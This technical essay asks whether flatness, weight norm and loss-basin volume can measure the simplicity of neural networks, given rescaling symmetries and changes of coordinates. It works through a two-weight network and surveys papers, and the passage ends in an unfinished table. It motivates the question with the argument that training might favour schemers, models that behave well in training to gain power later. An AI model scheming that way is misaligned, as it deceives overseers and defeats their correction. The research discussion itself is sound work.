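# Flatness, weight norm and volume as simplicity measures: dependence on symmetry and parameterization

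## What flatness, norm and volume measure

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights step by step until the function fits a set of examples. Large networks have billions of weights, usually far more than the fit requires, so many settings of the weights fit the examples about equally well. Some of these settings compute different functions, which agree on the training examples but differ on other inputs. Others compute the same function on every input and differ only in their weights.

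Researchers want to know which well-fitting networks are simple, mainly because they expect simple networks to do better on new data (to generalize). They commonly use three kinds of measures. Flatness is how little the fit worsens when the weights change slightly. Weight norm is the overall size of the weights. Volume is the amount of weight space in which the fit stays about as good. All three are defined in terms of the weights, so two weight settings that compute the same function can have different values. Here, a measure is well defined if it gives the same value for all weight settings that compute the same function.

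Measures of simplicity matter for an argument about schemers, models that behave well in training in order to gain power later for goals of their own. Many different goals would give a model a reason to scheme, so the simplest of them may be simpler than the goal its developers intended. If training favors simple networks, it may then favor schemers. Carlsmith's *Simplicity arguments* focuses on something like the number of parameters a network uses to encode its algorithm, and leaves open how to measure it. Flatness, norm and volume are natural candidates. But if a measure gives different values to two weight settings that compute the same function, "the schemer is simpler" can be true of one setting and false of the other, so the argument's premise has no definite truth value.

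### Weights, loss and the Hessian

We write θ for the list of all the network's weights. The loss L(θ) is a number that measures how badly the network with weights θ fits the training examples, and training adjusts θ to reduce L. A minimum is a value of θ where no small change to the weights lowers the loss.

At a minimum the slope is zero in every direction, so any difference between one minimum and another nearby has to come from curvature. The Hessian, H, is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. For a small change δ in the weights,

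L(θ + δ) ≈ L(θ) + ½ δᵀHδ.

The eigenvalues of H are the curvatures of the loss along a set of perpendicular directions. At a minimum, none of them is negative. Along a direction whose eigenvalue is zero, the loss is constant to second order.

A network with two weights is enough to show most of what follows:

f(x) = θ2·θ1·x.

It multiplies a number x by θ1 and then by θ2. Let the training examples come from the function c·x, with c a positive constant, and let the inputs have a mean square of one. Half the mean squared error is then

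L(θ1, θ2) = ½(θ1θ2 − c)².

The loss is zero wherever θ1θ2 = c. This equation describes a hyperbola, with one branch where both weights are positive and another where both are negative, and the network computes c·x at every point on it. With c = 1, the settings (1, 1), (10, 0.1) and (0.01, 100) all give the same function. The other level sets, where the loss is constant but above zero, are also hyperbolas. *Hide & Seek* (da Silva, Dangel and Oore, 2025) uses the same two-weight network as its opening illustration.

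The network θ2θ1x is a useful example because it behaves like part of a real network. A ReLU unit, a common building block of modern networks, outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. The one-unit ReLU network θ2·ReLU(θ1x) therefore equals θ2θ1x when θ1 and x are positive, so what holds along the positive branch of the hyperbola also holds for the ReLU network on positive inputs.

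With c = 1, the Hessian at the point (1, 1) is the 2×2 matrix of ones, which has eigenvalues 2 and 0. The curvature is 2 along the diagonal, where both weights grow together and their product changes, and 0 along the tangent to the hyperbola, where one weight grows as the other shrinks.

### Flatness

To compare two minima, we need to reduce the eigenvalues at each to a single number. The largest eigenvalue is the curvature in the steepest direction, and the trace is the sum of the curvatures over all the eigenvectors' directions. A high value of either means a sharp minimum and a low value a flat one. A third measure uses no derivatives. It is the largest increase in the loss over all changes δ of length at most a fixed radius ρ. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) also divides this increase by 1 + L(θ), which has no effect when the loss at the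 minimum is zero.

For a small radius, the measures are closely related. The formula above gives a worst rise of about ½ρ² times the largest eigenvalue. If δ is instead random, with independent normal components of variance ρ², the average rise is about ½ρ² times the trace. At (1, 1) in the two-weight network, with ρ = 0.1, the approximate worst rise is 0.01 and the exact value is 0.0107. The average rise is also about 0.01, because only one eigenvalue is nonzero and the trace therefore equals the largest eigenvalue. In a large network, the two can differ greatly.

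Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, ran an experiment that many later discussions start from. They trained six networks with batches of 256 examples, and again with batches containing a tenth of the training set. Both methods fitted the training data almost perfectly, but the large-batch networks reached much sharper minima and did worse on test data in all six cases, by 0.2 to 5.3 percentage points. Computing the Hessian would have taken too much computation, so they measured sharpness as the largest percentage rise in the loss within a small box around the minimum, with sides that grow with the size of each weight. For a deep convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small labeled photographs, this score was about 9 after small-batch training and about 925 after large-batch training. Even the sharp minima were steep in only about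 a twentieth of the directions.

The result is a correlation between sharpness and test scores across two training recipes. It doesn't establish whether sharpness contributed to the worse test scores or merely accompanied large batches. Each sharpness score also applies only to the weights at which training stopped, which are one of many settings that compute the same function.

### Weight norm

The squared weight norm is the sum of the squared weights. In the two-weight network it is θ1² + θ2², which equals 2 at (1, 1). Practitioners often add a multiple of it to the loss, a method known as weight decay, to get smaller weights with a slightly worse fit to the training data.

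Hochreiter and Schmidhuber point out in *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima* that weight decay can be derived from a Gaussian prior. This prior assumes, before any data is seen, that each weight comes from a bell curve centered on zero with standard deviation σ. The negative logarithm of the probability of a weight setting is then its squared norm divided by 2σ², plus a constant, so the most probable setting given the data minimizes the loss plus a multiple of the squared norm. Under this prior, a weight setting with a smaller norm is more probable before training.

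Unlike flatness, the norm does not depend on the loss. A parameter setting has the same norm whatever the data, and a network with a small norm may not fit the data at all. So the norm is informative only for comparing settings that already fit.

### Volume

Dinh and colleagues define flatness as the volume of the largest connected region that contains the minimum and in which the loss exceeds the minimum's by no more than a chosen tolerance ε. In the two-weight network, the region on the positive side is the strip between the hyperbolas θ1θ2 = c − √(2ε) and θ1θ2 = c + √(2ε). The strip has no ends, so its area is finite only if one limits the range of the weights or counts distant settings less, for example according to the distribution from which the initial weights are drawn.

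Flatness and volume are different measures, though the literature often conflates them. They are linked where the loss is a quadratic bowl. Moving a distance δ from the minimum along a direction of curvature h raises the loss by ½hδ², so the loss stays within ε of its minimum for moves of up to √(2ε/h) each way, and a flatter bowl is wider. In a long curved valley, the Hessian at one point on the floor measures how steep the walls are, but not how far the valley extends.

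Hochreiter and Schmidhuber approximate the volume of the region with the volume of a box around the minimum, because an algorithm can work with a box. The box's edges are parallel to the weight axes. Its half-widths, Δw, one for each weight, are as large as they can be while the error stays tolerable when all the weights move at once.

### Why a wide region needs fewer bits

The idea that these quantities measure simplicity comes from the theory of minimum description length. Suppose a sender wants to transmit the correct outputs for a set of inputs that the receiver already has. The sender can transmit a network, followed by corrections to its predictions. A good network makes the corrections short, but the sender must also transmit its weights, which are real numbers and have to be rounded. A few digits per weight are enough at a flat minimum, but a sharp minimum requires many digits because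 coarse rounding ruins the fit. The theory holds that the networks with the shortest descriptions generalize best.

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber quantify this by assigning −log Δw to each weight with half-width Δw and summing over all the network's weights. Their algorithm adds an approximation of that sum to the training error. *Flat Minima* (1997) gives a longer version of the argument and is the usual reference for it.

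In the two-weight network, suppose c = 1, the tolerated loss is 0.01, and each weight ranges from 0 to 2. The largest box with equal sides around (1, 1) has half-widths of 0.068, so specifying each weight to within that box takes log₂(1/0.068), or about 3.9 bits. The two weights together take about 7.7 bits. If the tolerance is a hundred times stricter, the half-widths shrink to 0.007 and each weight takes about 7.1 bits. In general, in a bowl, making the tolerance four times stricter adds one bit per weight, and so does making the curvature four times greater, so the bit count depends on the Hessian.

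The squared norm can also be read as part of a description length. If sender and receiver agree on a code based on the Gaussian prior, encoding a weight θ to precision Δw takes θ²/(2σ² ln 2) + log₂(1/Δw) bits, plus a constant. Summed over the weights, the first term is proportional to the squared norm. The second term grows as the weights are specified more precisely, and it is the only one Hochreiter and Schmidhuber count.

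That omission makes a visible difference in their experiments. In one of them, networks had to decide whether the first coordinate of a noisy point in the plane was above zero. They had 200 training points, and the noise meant that no classifier could err on less than 9.27 percent of cases. Ten conventionally trained networks came out between 1.1 and 1.4 percentage points above this floor. Ten networks with the same starting weights, trained with the flatness term, were never more than 0.25 points above it. In the end these had a single working hidden unit, with a weight of 30 or −30 on the coordinate that mattered. By the count of bits the result is a very simple network, and its squared norm is at least 900. Flatness and small norm can pull in different directions even when both are doing duty as "simplicity". (The tasks were tiny by present standards, so the error rates say little about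 large models.)

The bit count for the box is higher than the function requires. Only the product θ1θ2 affects the function in the two-weight network. Sending the product alone, from the same range of 0 to 2 and to within 0.14, would take about 2.8 bits. The box takes 7.7 bits because it restricts both weights to narrow ranges, even though the function stays the same when they move together along the hyperbola.

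Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, explain why the older theory goes wrong here. Classical treatments assume that each weight setting gives a different distribution over outputs and that no direction in weight space is free. Neural networks violate both assumptions. Urdshals and colleagues therefore drop the box and give each function (more exactly, each small neighborhood of output distributions) a code of length

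log( total volume of weight space / volume of the weights that lie within ε of it ).

Free directions now shorten the code, as they should. With d weights and a bowl-shaped minimum, the code length grows like (d/2)·log(1/ε) as the tolerance ε shrinks. If one direction is free, the factor is (d − 1)/2, and more complicated shapes can lower it further. To test these counts in practice, they rounded the weights of Pythia language models, with up to 6.9 billion parameters, to increasingly coarse grids. Over a long stretch of training, the coarsest grid they could use before the loss rose too far tracked their estimates of how quickly the low-loss volume shrinks.

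So networks with more volume are simpler to specify, but only relative to a given architecture and choice of coordinates. The code is short for functions that occupy much of this architecture's weight space, with volume measured evenly in these weights. A sender and receiver who had agreed on other coordinates would need codes of different lengths. Dinh and colleagues suspect that this dependence on coordinates is where the problem with flat minima starts. The Bayesian arguments for flat minima rest on a divergence between probability distributions, which does not depend on how the distributions are parameterized, whereas flatness does depend on parameterization.

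### Symmetries of real networks

Equivalent solutions like those on the hyperbola also occur beyond the toy model. A symmetry is a transformation of the weights, within one parameter space, that leaves the network's function unchanged on every input. The orbit of a weight setting is the set of all settings that symmetries connect to it. The positive branch of the hyperbola is a single orbit, because multiplying θ1 by any positive α and dividing θ2 by α leaves their product unchanged.

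Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, survey the known cases. Five of them turn up in most architectures:

- Permutation of units: swap two hidden units of a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, and the next layer receives the same sum.
- ReLU rescaling: multiply the weights into a ReLU unit, including its bias, by a positive number and divide the weights out of it by the same number.
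- Scale before normalization: a normalization layer divides its inputs by their own spread, so multiplying all the weights just before it by a positive number has no effect.
- Translation before softmax: softmax turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total, so a constant added to every bias before it cancels.
- Query and key matrices: attention, the part of a transformer that relates one word to another, scores each pair through the product of a query matrix and a key matrix, so one can insert an invertible matrix and its inverse between the two.

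Permutations are discrete symmetries that produce separate copies of a network in weight space. Each copy has the same curvature and norm as the original, because a permutation only reorders the weights. The other four symmetries are continuous and trace out curves or surfaces, along which the curvature and norm can change.

The amount of freedom varies with the architecture. A ReLU layer has one free scale per hidden unit. In the original design of attention, a head of size 128 has 128² = 16,384 free numbers in the matrix inserted between the query and key matrices. Many leading models now use rotary position encoding, which rotates the query and key vectors by angles that depend on the positions of the words. Because this rotation comes between the two matrices, an inserted matrix cancels against its inverse only if it commutes with the rotation at every distance between words. *Functional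 Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) shows that only matrices that scale and rotate each pair of coordinates separately meet this condition. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) shows that the number of free numbers then equals the head size, which is 128 here. The value and output matrices of the same head have no rotation between them, so a matrix inserted there still has 16,384 free numbers.

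There are other symmetries besides these five. *ARO* (2026), a paper on training methods for large models, describes one that spans a whole transformer. Rotating the shared vector that every layer reads from and adds to doesn't change the model's output, provided the weights of all the layers are rotated to match.

Whether all the symmetries are known depends on the architecture. For networks built from the smooth tanh function, permutations and sign flips account for all the redundancy, under known conditions. ReLU networks have redundancy that rescaling doesn't account for. For example, a unit that computes ReLU(ax + b) outputs zero everywhere whether (a, b) is (0, 0) or (0, −1), but no rescaling turns the first setting into the second. Zhao, Walters and colleagues (2026) say in *Discovering Symmetries in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* that the question is open for most other architectures.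 A measure that accounts for every known symmetry may therefore still vary between equivalent networks.

Many papers use the word "reparameterization" for both symmetries and changes of coordinates. A symmetry maps one weight setting to another in the same space, while a change of coordinates describes the same weight setting with different numbers. For example, recording the logarithms of θ1 and θ2 instead of the weights themselves turns the positive branch of the hyperbola into a straight line. The functions stay the same, but distances, curvatures and volumes change. Da Silva and colleagues treat the two problems separately because they have different remedies, and a measure can be invariant under symmetries but not under changes of coordinates, or the reverse.

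Some transformations preserve the training loss but not the function. Zhao, Walters and colleagues construct a family of them for a network with one hidden layer and more hidden units than training examples. After almost any change to one hidden unit, adjusting the outgoing weights of as many other units as there are examples restores the exact outputs on those examples, but outputs on other inputs may differ. The low-loss region around a trained network can therefore contain many functions besides the one it computes, and a volume defined by the training loss alone includes them all.

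## How rescaling weights turns a flat minimum into a sharp one

The two-weight network computes the same function, with zero loss, at weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1). But adding 0.1 to θ2 raises the output by 10 percent at (1, 1) and doubles it at (10, 0.1). Dinh and colleagues used this difference to prove a series of theorems about ReLU networks. A network's flatness can change while its function, and therefore its performance on new data, stays the same. They conclude that flatness, as usually defined, cannot by itself explain why some networks generalize better than others.

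### How the Hessian changes along an orbit

The theorems use the rescaling symmetry of ReLU networks, which follows from positive homogeneity: for any positive number α, ReLU(αz) = α·ReLU(z). Take a network with one hidden layer, and let θ1 and θ2 stand for all the weights into and out of that layer. The map

(θ1, θ2) → (αθ1, θ2/α)

leaves the function unchanged. Pal and Rai (2026), in *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks*, use a separate factor for each hidden unit, which gives a much larger orbit, but one factor for the whole layer is enough for the theorems.

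Because the function stays the same, so does the loss:

L(αθ1, θ2/α) = L(θ1, θ2).

Differentiating both sides shows how the slopes change. By the chain rule, the slope along a first-layer weight at the new point is the old slope divided by α, and the slope along a second-layer weight is α times the old one. A second derivative picks up one such factor for each of its two weights. Curvatures within the first layer therefore change by a factor of 1/α², curvatures within the second layer change by α², and mixed derivatives between the layers keep their values. In matrix form,

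H(new) = D · H(old) · D,

where D is a diagonal matrix with 1/α for every first-layer weight and α for every second-layer weight.

At a minimum of the two-weight network, the Hessian has θ2² and θ1² on its diagonal and c in the other two places. Its determinant is zero, so one eigenvalue is zero and the other equals the trace, θ1² + θ2². With c = 1, three settings that all compute f(x) = x have these curvatures:

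| Weights (θ1, θ2) | Curvature along θ1 | Curvature along θ2 | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| (10, 0.1) | 0.01 | 100 | 100.01 |
| (0.01, 100) | 10,000 | 0.0001 | 10,000.0001 |

The trace cannot fall below 2c in this network, since θ1² + θ2² is at least 2θ1θ2. So (1, 1) is the flattest setting for c = 1, and rescaling can only make it sharper. *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks* (2026) studies the same orbits as a way to speed up training. Some settings on an orbit have a better-conditioned Hessian (a smaller ratio between the largest and smallest curvatures) than others, although rescaling cannot improve the ratio in every case.

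The argument applies wherever one group of weights can grow and another shrink without changing the function. Some activations multiply their output by αᵖ when their input is multiplied by α; for squared ReLU, p = 2. Zhao and colleagues compensate for this by dividing the outgoing weights by αᵖ. The argument also applies to the query and key matrices of an attention head. It doesn't apply to ordinary tanh networks, because their symmetries are permutations and sign flips, which don't change the eigenvalues of the Hessian.

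### Sharpness without limit

Suppose the Hessian at some minimum is not zero. Its eigenvalues are all nonnegative, so its trace is positive and at least one diagonal entry, γ, must be positive. If γ belongs to a first-layer weight, rescaling changes it to γ/α², which becomes arbitrarily large as α approaches zero. If γ belongs to a second-layer weight, a large α has the same effect. The largest eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix is at least as large as any diagonal entry, and at a minimum the trace is at least as large as the largest eigenvalue. Both measures of sharpness can therefore grow without limit while the function stays fixed.

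Rescaling can reverse flatness comparisons between different functions. If network A generalizes better than network B and sits at a flatter minimum, some rescaling of A generalizes exactly as well but is sharper than B. Likewise, if a model with the intended goal has a flatter minimum than a schemer, rescaling the first model's weights can make its minimum sharper than the schemer's without changing its behavior.

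Some definitions of a wide minimum tolerate a few large eigenvalues, so one steep direction may not be enough to make a minimum sharp. Even the sharp minima that Keskar and colleagues found were steep in only a small share of directions. Dinh and colleagues therefore prove a stronger result for deep networks. In a network with K layers of weights, one can multiply each layer by its own positive factor, provided that the factors multiply to 1. If one multiplies the layer with the fewest weights by β^(K−1) and divides every other layer by β, all curvatures among the other layers' weights grow by a factor of β².

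Let r be the number of nonzero eigenvalues of the original Hessian and n the number of weights in the smallest layer. Deleting that layer's rows and columns from the Hessian lowers the number of nonzero eigenvalues by at most n, so the remaining block has at least r − n. Rescaling multiplies each of these by β². The full Hessian has at least as many eigenvalues above any threshold as the block does, so at least r − n of its eigenvalues grow without limit as β increases. With 5,000 nonzero eigenvalues and a smallest layer of 1,000 weights, at least 4,000 directions can be made arbitrarily steep.

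The result is strongest for thin, deep networks. If the smallest layer has at least as many weights (n) as the Hessian has nonzero eigenvalues (r), then r − n is zero or negative and the bound guarantees nothing. In the two-weight network, r and n are both 1, but the single nonzero eigenvalue still grows without limit.

### Worst-case sharpness in a fixed ball

Rescaling also changes the largest rise in the loss within a distance ρ of the minimum, a measure that involves no derivatives. We can choose α so that the first-layer weights, taken together as one vector, have length ρ. A step of length ρ can then set all those weights to zero. At that point the network gives the same output for every input, so its loss is at least as high as that of the best constant function. Every minimum therefore has an equivalent from which a step of length ρ can make the network ignore its input.

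In the two-weight network with c = 1 and ρ = 0.1, the worst rise in the loss at (1, 1) is 0.0107. At (0.1, 10), a step of 0.1 can bring θ1 to zero, and the worst rise is 0.50. At (0.01, 100), the same step can bring θ1 to 0.11, so the network outputs 11x instead of x and the loss rises by 50.

Rescaling also changes the sharpness score of Keskar and colleagues, even though they used a box with wider sides for larger weights. The box's half-width for a weight w is ε(|w| + 1), where ε is a small constant. Because of the added 1, the half-width is never smaller than ε, so a weight of size ε or less can still reach zero within the box. With ε = 0.001, the score for the two-weight network is about 0.0008 at (1, 1) and about 50 at (0.001, 1000).

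They also computed a second version of the score, which measured the worst rise only within random 100-dimensional slices of weight space, to guard against a large score that comes from a tiny part of the space. For the deep convolutional network on CIFAR-10, this score was about 1 after small-batch training and 25 after large-batch training. Dinh and colleagues say that they could not show a similar problem for random slices by rescaling alone. Their proof for the full space requires the ball to contain a point where the whole first layer is zero, and a random slice through a space with millions of dimensions will almost certainly miss all such points.

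The trace of the Hessian gives a reason to doubt that the measure is invariant, even without a proof that it changes. The curvature at a minimum, averaged over random directions, equals the trace divided by the number of weights. This average is 1 at (1, 1) and about 50 at (10, 0.1). In larger networks it can also grow without limit, because the trace can. The largest curvature within a random slice is on average at least this high, so for small enough steps, sharpness in random slices depends on the scaling of the weights, though a network with millions of weights needs a more extreme rescaling to show it.

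### Every minimum has infinite volume

Volume has a different defect. The connected region of low loss around almost every minimum of a ReLU network has infinite volume, so volume cannot distinguish between these minima.

We can draw a box around any minimum where neither layer's weights are all zero, small enough that the loss stays within the tolerance everywhere inside. The rescaling map carries this box to a new region with the same losses. If the first layer has n1 weights and the second n2, the map multiplies n1 coordinates by α and divides the other n2 by α, so it multiplies the volume by α^(n1 − n2). When the layers differ in size, a suitable α makes the volume arbitrarily large. For example, a network with 784 inputs, 100 hidden units and 10 outputs has 78,400 weights in its first layer and 1,000 in its second. Doubling the first layer's weights and halving the second's multiplies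 the volume of the box by 2^77,400.

When the layers have the same size, rescaling preserves the box's volume, but a large enough α moves the box so far that it no longer overlaps its original position. Repeating the rescaling produces infinitely many non-overlapping boxes of equal volume. They all belong to one connected region, because α can vary continuously from each value to the next while the loss stays within the tolerance.

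In the two-weight network with c = 1 and a tolerance of 0.01, the part of the low-loss strip between θ1 = 1 and θ1 = 10 has an area of 0.65. The part between 10 and 100 has the same area, as does every further tenfold stretch, so the total area is infinite. The total is also infinite for any other positive c, so volume counted this way cannot rank minima. Weighting the region by a Gaussian distribution over the weights makes the total finite.

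### Modest rescalings of trained networks

The theorems allow α to be arbitrarily extreme, which leaves open whether ordinary factors matter in practice. Pal and Rai tested this on the Laplace evidence, an estimate of how probable a model makes its training data, which researchers use to choose between models. It contains a curvature term and the squared weight norm, and both vary across rescaled weights that compute the same function.

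They trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, and made 20 rescaled copies. Each hidden unit got its own random factor, usually between about 0.4 and 2.7. The copies' outputs differed from the original's by less than 0.00001, but their evidence scores spanned 34,700 nats (units of natural logarithm). A difference of a few nats is normally enough to choose between two models.

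They then compared two networks trained on CIFAR-10, with hidden layers of 64 and 128 units. With both networks in a standard scaling, the evidence favored the narrower one by 12,400 nats. Rescaling both by random factors of the same typical strength almost never changed the order. But when they rescaled the narrower network strongly and the wider one weakly, the evidence favored the wider one in all 400 comparisons. The ranking is therefore easy to reverse, but doing so reliably required rescaling one network more strongly than the other. One reply to Dinh and colleagues is that ordinary training never reaches such badly scaled weights.

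The experiment doesn't isolate curvature, because it also changes the weight norm. The Hessian is also still useful for studying training. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the ordinary Hessian, rather than an invariant replacement, governs how stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, moves through weight space. Predicting where training goes next therefore requires the curvature at the current weights, even if an equivalent network has different curvature.

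### Changing the coordinates

Dinh and colleagues have a second argument, which requires no symmetry and so applies to tanh networks as well. Describe the same family of functions with new parameters η, related to the old ones by θ = g(η). The loss as a function of η is L(g(η)), and at a minimum its Hessian is

H(in η) = Jᵀ · H(in θ) · J,

where J is the matrix of derivatives of g. (Away from a minimum there is another term, which depends on the slope.) Choosing g amounts to choosing J, so the curvature at a given minimum can be made large or small.

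In the two-weight network, changing the units of the weights can reverse which of two settings is flatter without changing either network. Let η1 = θ1/10 and η2 = 10θ2. Since η1η2 = θ1θ2, the loss has the same formula in both coordinate systems. But the setting with weights (10, 0.1) now has coordinates (1, 1) and a Hessian trace of 2, while the setting with weights (1, 1) has coordinates (0.1, 10) and a trace of 100.01, so their ranking is reversed. If we instead use the logarithms of the weights as coordinates, every entry of the Hessian equals c² at every point on the positive branch, so all the settings on it are equally flat.

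Dinh and colleagues also construct local changes of coordinates, which stretch or compress the space inside a small ball around one chosen minimum and leave everything outside it unchanged. A few such maps can put any finite list of minima in any order of flatness.

These constructions may look contrived, but practitioners change coordinates too. Weight normalization, a technique for speeding up training, replaces the weight vector w of a unit with a scale s and a vector v:

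w = s · v/‖v‖.

Only the direction of v matters here, so multiplying v by any positive number leaves w and the function unchanged, without shrinking any other weight. A sideways step of 0.1 turns w by nearly 6 degrees if v has length 1, but by less than 0.06 degrees if v has length 100. The curvature with respect to v is therefore inversely proportional to the square of its length, and any minimum with some curvature in these directions can be made arbitrarily sharp or flat in v without changing the function. Rescaling the two-weight network could not make its minimum arbitrarily flat, because its trace has a positive lower bound. Lengthening v also brings the largest rise in loss over steps of a given size in v arbitrarily close to zero, both in random slices and in the full space.

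Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig (2023), in *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization*, computed a trained network's Laplace evidence in its ordinary weights and again after rewriting the same network with weight normalization. The part of the score that measures fit was −143.4 both times. The total fell from −212.7 to −227.1, a drop of more than 14 nats, although the rewriting changed none of the network's predictions.

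An advocate of flatness can answer that everyone should measure flatness in the ordinary weights. This is consistent with Dinh and colleagues, who conclude only that a link between flatness and generalization has no meaning until someone specifies the parameterization. The advocate then has to explain why the ordinary weights are the right ones. One possible reason is that training takes its steps in those weights, but that concerns training rather than the simplicity of the function.

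Measuring simplicity by a property of the function itself does not automatically avoid the difficulty. For example, a measure based on how little the output changes when the input changes slightly depends on how the inputs are represented. Recording an input length in meters instead of centimeters makes the slope of the function a hundred times larger. Dinh and colleagues make this point about standard preprocessing steps such as rescaling each input feature to a common spread.

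### One space or two

The formulas for the two arguments look almost the same because both place the Hessian between two copies of another matrix. Both examples in the two-weight network also use a factor of 10. Kristiadi and colleagues distinguish the arguments by the number of spaces and loss functions involved. A symmetry relates two different points in one space that have the same value under one loss function, while a change of coordinates involves two spaces and two loss functions.

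The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) are different settings that give the same function. With ordinary distance, the loss is steeper around one than around the other, and any good description of weight space should preserve that difference. But the difference can't be used to decide which function is simpler, because there is only one function. A change of units, by contrast, gives different traces for a single setting. The weights (1, 1) have traces of 2 and 100.01 because step length is measured differently in each case, and the traces agree again if one converts the lengths along with the coordinates. Kristiadi and colleagues propose this repair and leave symmetries to future work.

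### Three tests for a measure

A measure of the simplicity of functions should pass three tests.

A measure passes the orbit test if it has the same value at all weight settings that symmetries connect. The trace, the largest eigenvalue and the worst rise in a fixed ball all fail. Invariance to rescaling alone is not enough to pass. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, point out that a measure can be constant under rescaling and still vary under other changes that preserve the function. The test does not cover changes that preserve only the outputs on the training data, so a measure may give the resulting functions different values. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) describes one kind of such change, which includes changing the weights from a pixel that is black in every training image.

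A measure passes the coordinate test if its value stays the same when the same family of functions is described with different parameters. A measure can pass the orbit test for rescaling and fail this one. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) proposes an entropy of the Hessian's eigenvalues, computed after dividing them by their sum. If rescaling multiplies all the curvatures of a layer by the same factor, the division cancels that factor. But a nonlinear change of coordinates alters the eigenvalues unevenly, so the entropy changes.

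A measure passes the discrimination test if it still has different values for different functions. This test is needed because a measure that assigns the number 7 to every network passes the other two. The unweighted volume of the low-loss region passes the orbit test, because it is infinite at every point of the hyperbola, but it fails the discrimination test, because it is infinite for every positive c. It also fails the coordinate test, because replacing each positive weight θ by θ/(1 + θ) maps all pairs of positive weights into a square of area 1, which makes the volume finite.

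A quantity that fails these tests can still be useful in training. Cheng and colleagues give the example of weight decay, which penalizes the squared norm and often improves test performance, even though rescaling can change a network's norm without changing its function. The tests matter when someone uses the quantity to say that one function is simpler than another.

Cheng and colleagues also define the function norm, which is the overall size of a network's outputs on a fixed set of inputs. For the function c·x, it is proportional to c. It passes the orbit and coordinate tests because it depends only on the outputs, not on the weights. It also usually differs between functions whose outputs differ on those inputs. But it is the same for any two networks that agree on those inputs, even if they differ elsewhere. A schemer and a model with the intended goal might be two such networks if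 the inputs came from training.

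## Whether training singles out one weight setting

Gradient descent has no step that rescales the weights (1, 1) to (10, 0.1), although anyone can do this by hand. It starts from particular weights and moves downhill in particular coordinates, so it may reach only one point of each orbit. Flatness at that point would then be a definite number, even though the function alone doesn't determine it. This is the strongest reply to the rescaling argument, but it works only if training ends at a predictable point of the orbit and flatness there is related to something that matters about the function, such as how well it does on new data.

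### What gradient flow keeps constant

The simplest model of training is gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Write r = θ1θ2 − c for the error of the two-weight network. Under gradient flow the weights move at the speeds

dθ1/dt = −rθ2 and dθ2/dt = −rθ1.

Both θ1² and θ2² then change at the same rate, −2rθ1θ2, so their difference, the imbalance Q = θ1² − θ2², stays constant throughout training. Josz (2026), in *Implicit regularization of normalized gradient descent*, derives the same law for this loss without the factor ½.

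The imbalance Q determines how sharp the final minimum is. At a minimum θ1θ2 = c, so the trace of the Hessian, θ1² + θ2², equals √(Q² + 4c²). With c = 1, a run that starts at (0.01, 0.01) has Q = 0 and ends at (1, 1), where the trace is 2. A run that starts at (10, 0) has Q = 100 and ends within 0.001 of (10, 0.1), where the trace is about 100. Both runs learn f(x) = x, and only the initial weights were set differently.

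The law follows from the rescaling symmetry, so it holds in larger networks too. If we differentiate L(αθ1, θ2/α) = L(θ1, θ2) with respect to α at α = 1, we get

θ1·∇1L = θ2·∇2L,

where ∇1L and ∇2L are the slopes along the two groups of weights. Under gradient flow ‖θ1‖² changes at the rate −2θ1·∇1L and ‖θ2‖² at the rate −2θ2·∇2L. The two rates are equal, so ‖θ1‖² − ‖θ2‖² is constant. *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models* (2018) proves this for every neuron separately: gradient flow preserves the squared norm of its incoming weights minus that of its outgoing weights.

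Gradient flow conserves one imbalance per hidden unit in a ReLU layer, and each unit has one free scale. Scaling a unit's incoming weights up and its outgoing weights down always raises its imbalance, so exactly one point on each rescaling orbit has the imbalances set at initialization. *Abide by the Law and Follow the Flow* (2023) shows that, in the settings it analyzes, gradient flow conserves no quantities independent of those already known.

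If the initial weights are small enough, the function nearly determines the flatness that training reaches. With both initial weights below 0.1, the imbalance is at most 0.01, and the final trace differs from 2c by less than 0.0001 when c = 1. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) proves that, in a broader class of networks, weights that start with the smallest norm on their orbit keep that property throughout gradient flow. But ordinary initialization is not balanced. One common scheme gives each weight a variance of 2 divided by the number of inputs to its layer. In a network with 784 inputs, 100 hidden units and 10 outputs, a hidden unit's incoming weights then have a squared norm of about 2, and its outgoing weights about 0.2.

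The law fails for activations that don't commute with scaling, such as tanh. *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (2026) derives how fast the layer imbalance changes in that case. Momentum, which carries part of each step into the next, also changes the law. For linear networks, *Keep the Momentum* (2024) finds conserved quantities that depend on the velocity of the weights and on elapsed time, so the initial weights alone no longer determine them.

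### What a finite step size rules out

Real training takes steps of finite size η. Near a minimum, one gradient descent step multiplies a small displacement along a Hessian eigenvector by 1 − ηλ, where λ is the eigenvalue. If λ is above 2/η, this factor is below −1, so the weights jump back and forth across the minimum and land farther away each time. Gradient descent cannot converge to such a minimum unless a step happens to land exactly on it.

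With η = 0.1, the limit is 20. In the two-weight network with c = 1, only the part of the hyperbola between (0.22, 4.47) and (4.47, 0.22) is within this limit. At (10, 0.1), each step multiplies a tiny error by about −9.

Finite steps also break the conservation law. Medeiros (2026), in *Conservation Law Breaking at the Edge of Stability*, shows that each step changes the difference between two adjacent layers' squared norms by exactly η² times the difference between their squared gradient norms. In the two-weight network, this means that a step multiplies the imbalance by

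1 − η²r².

The imbalance hardly changes while the error is small compared with 1/η, but large errors can remove most of it. The start at (10, 0) therefore has three different outcomes at three step sizes:

| Step size η | Limit 2/η | Where training ends | Trace there |
|---|---|---|---|
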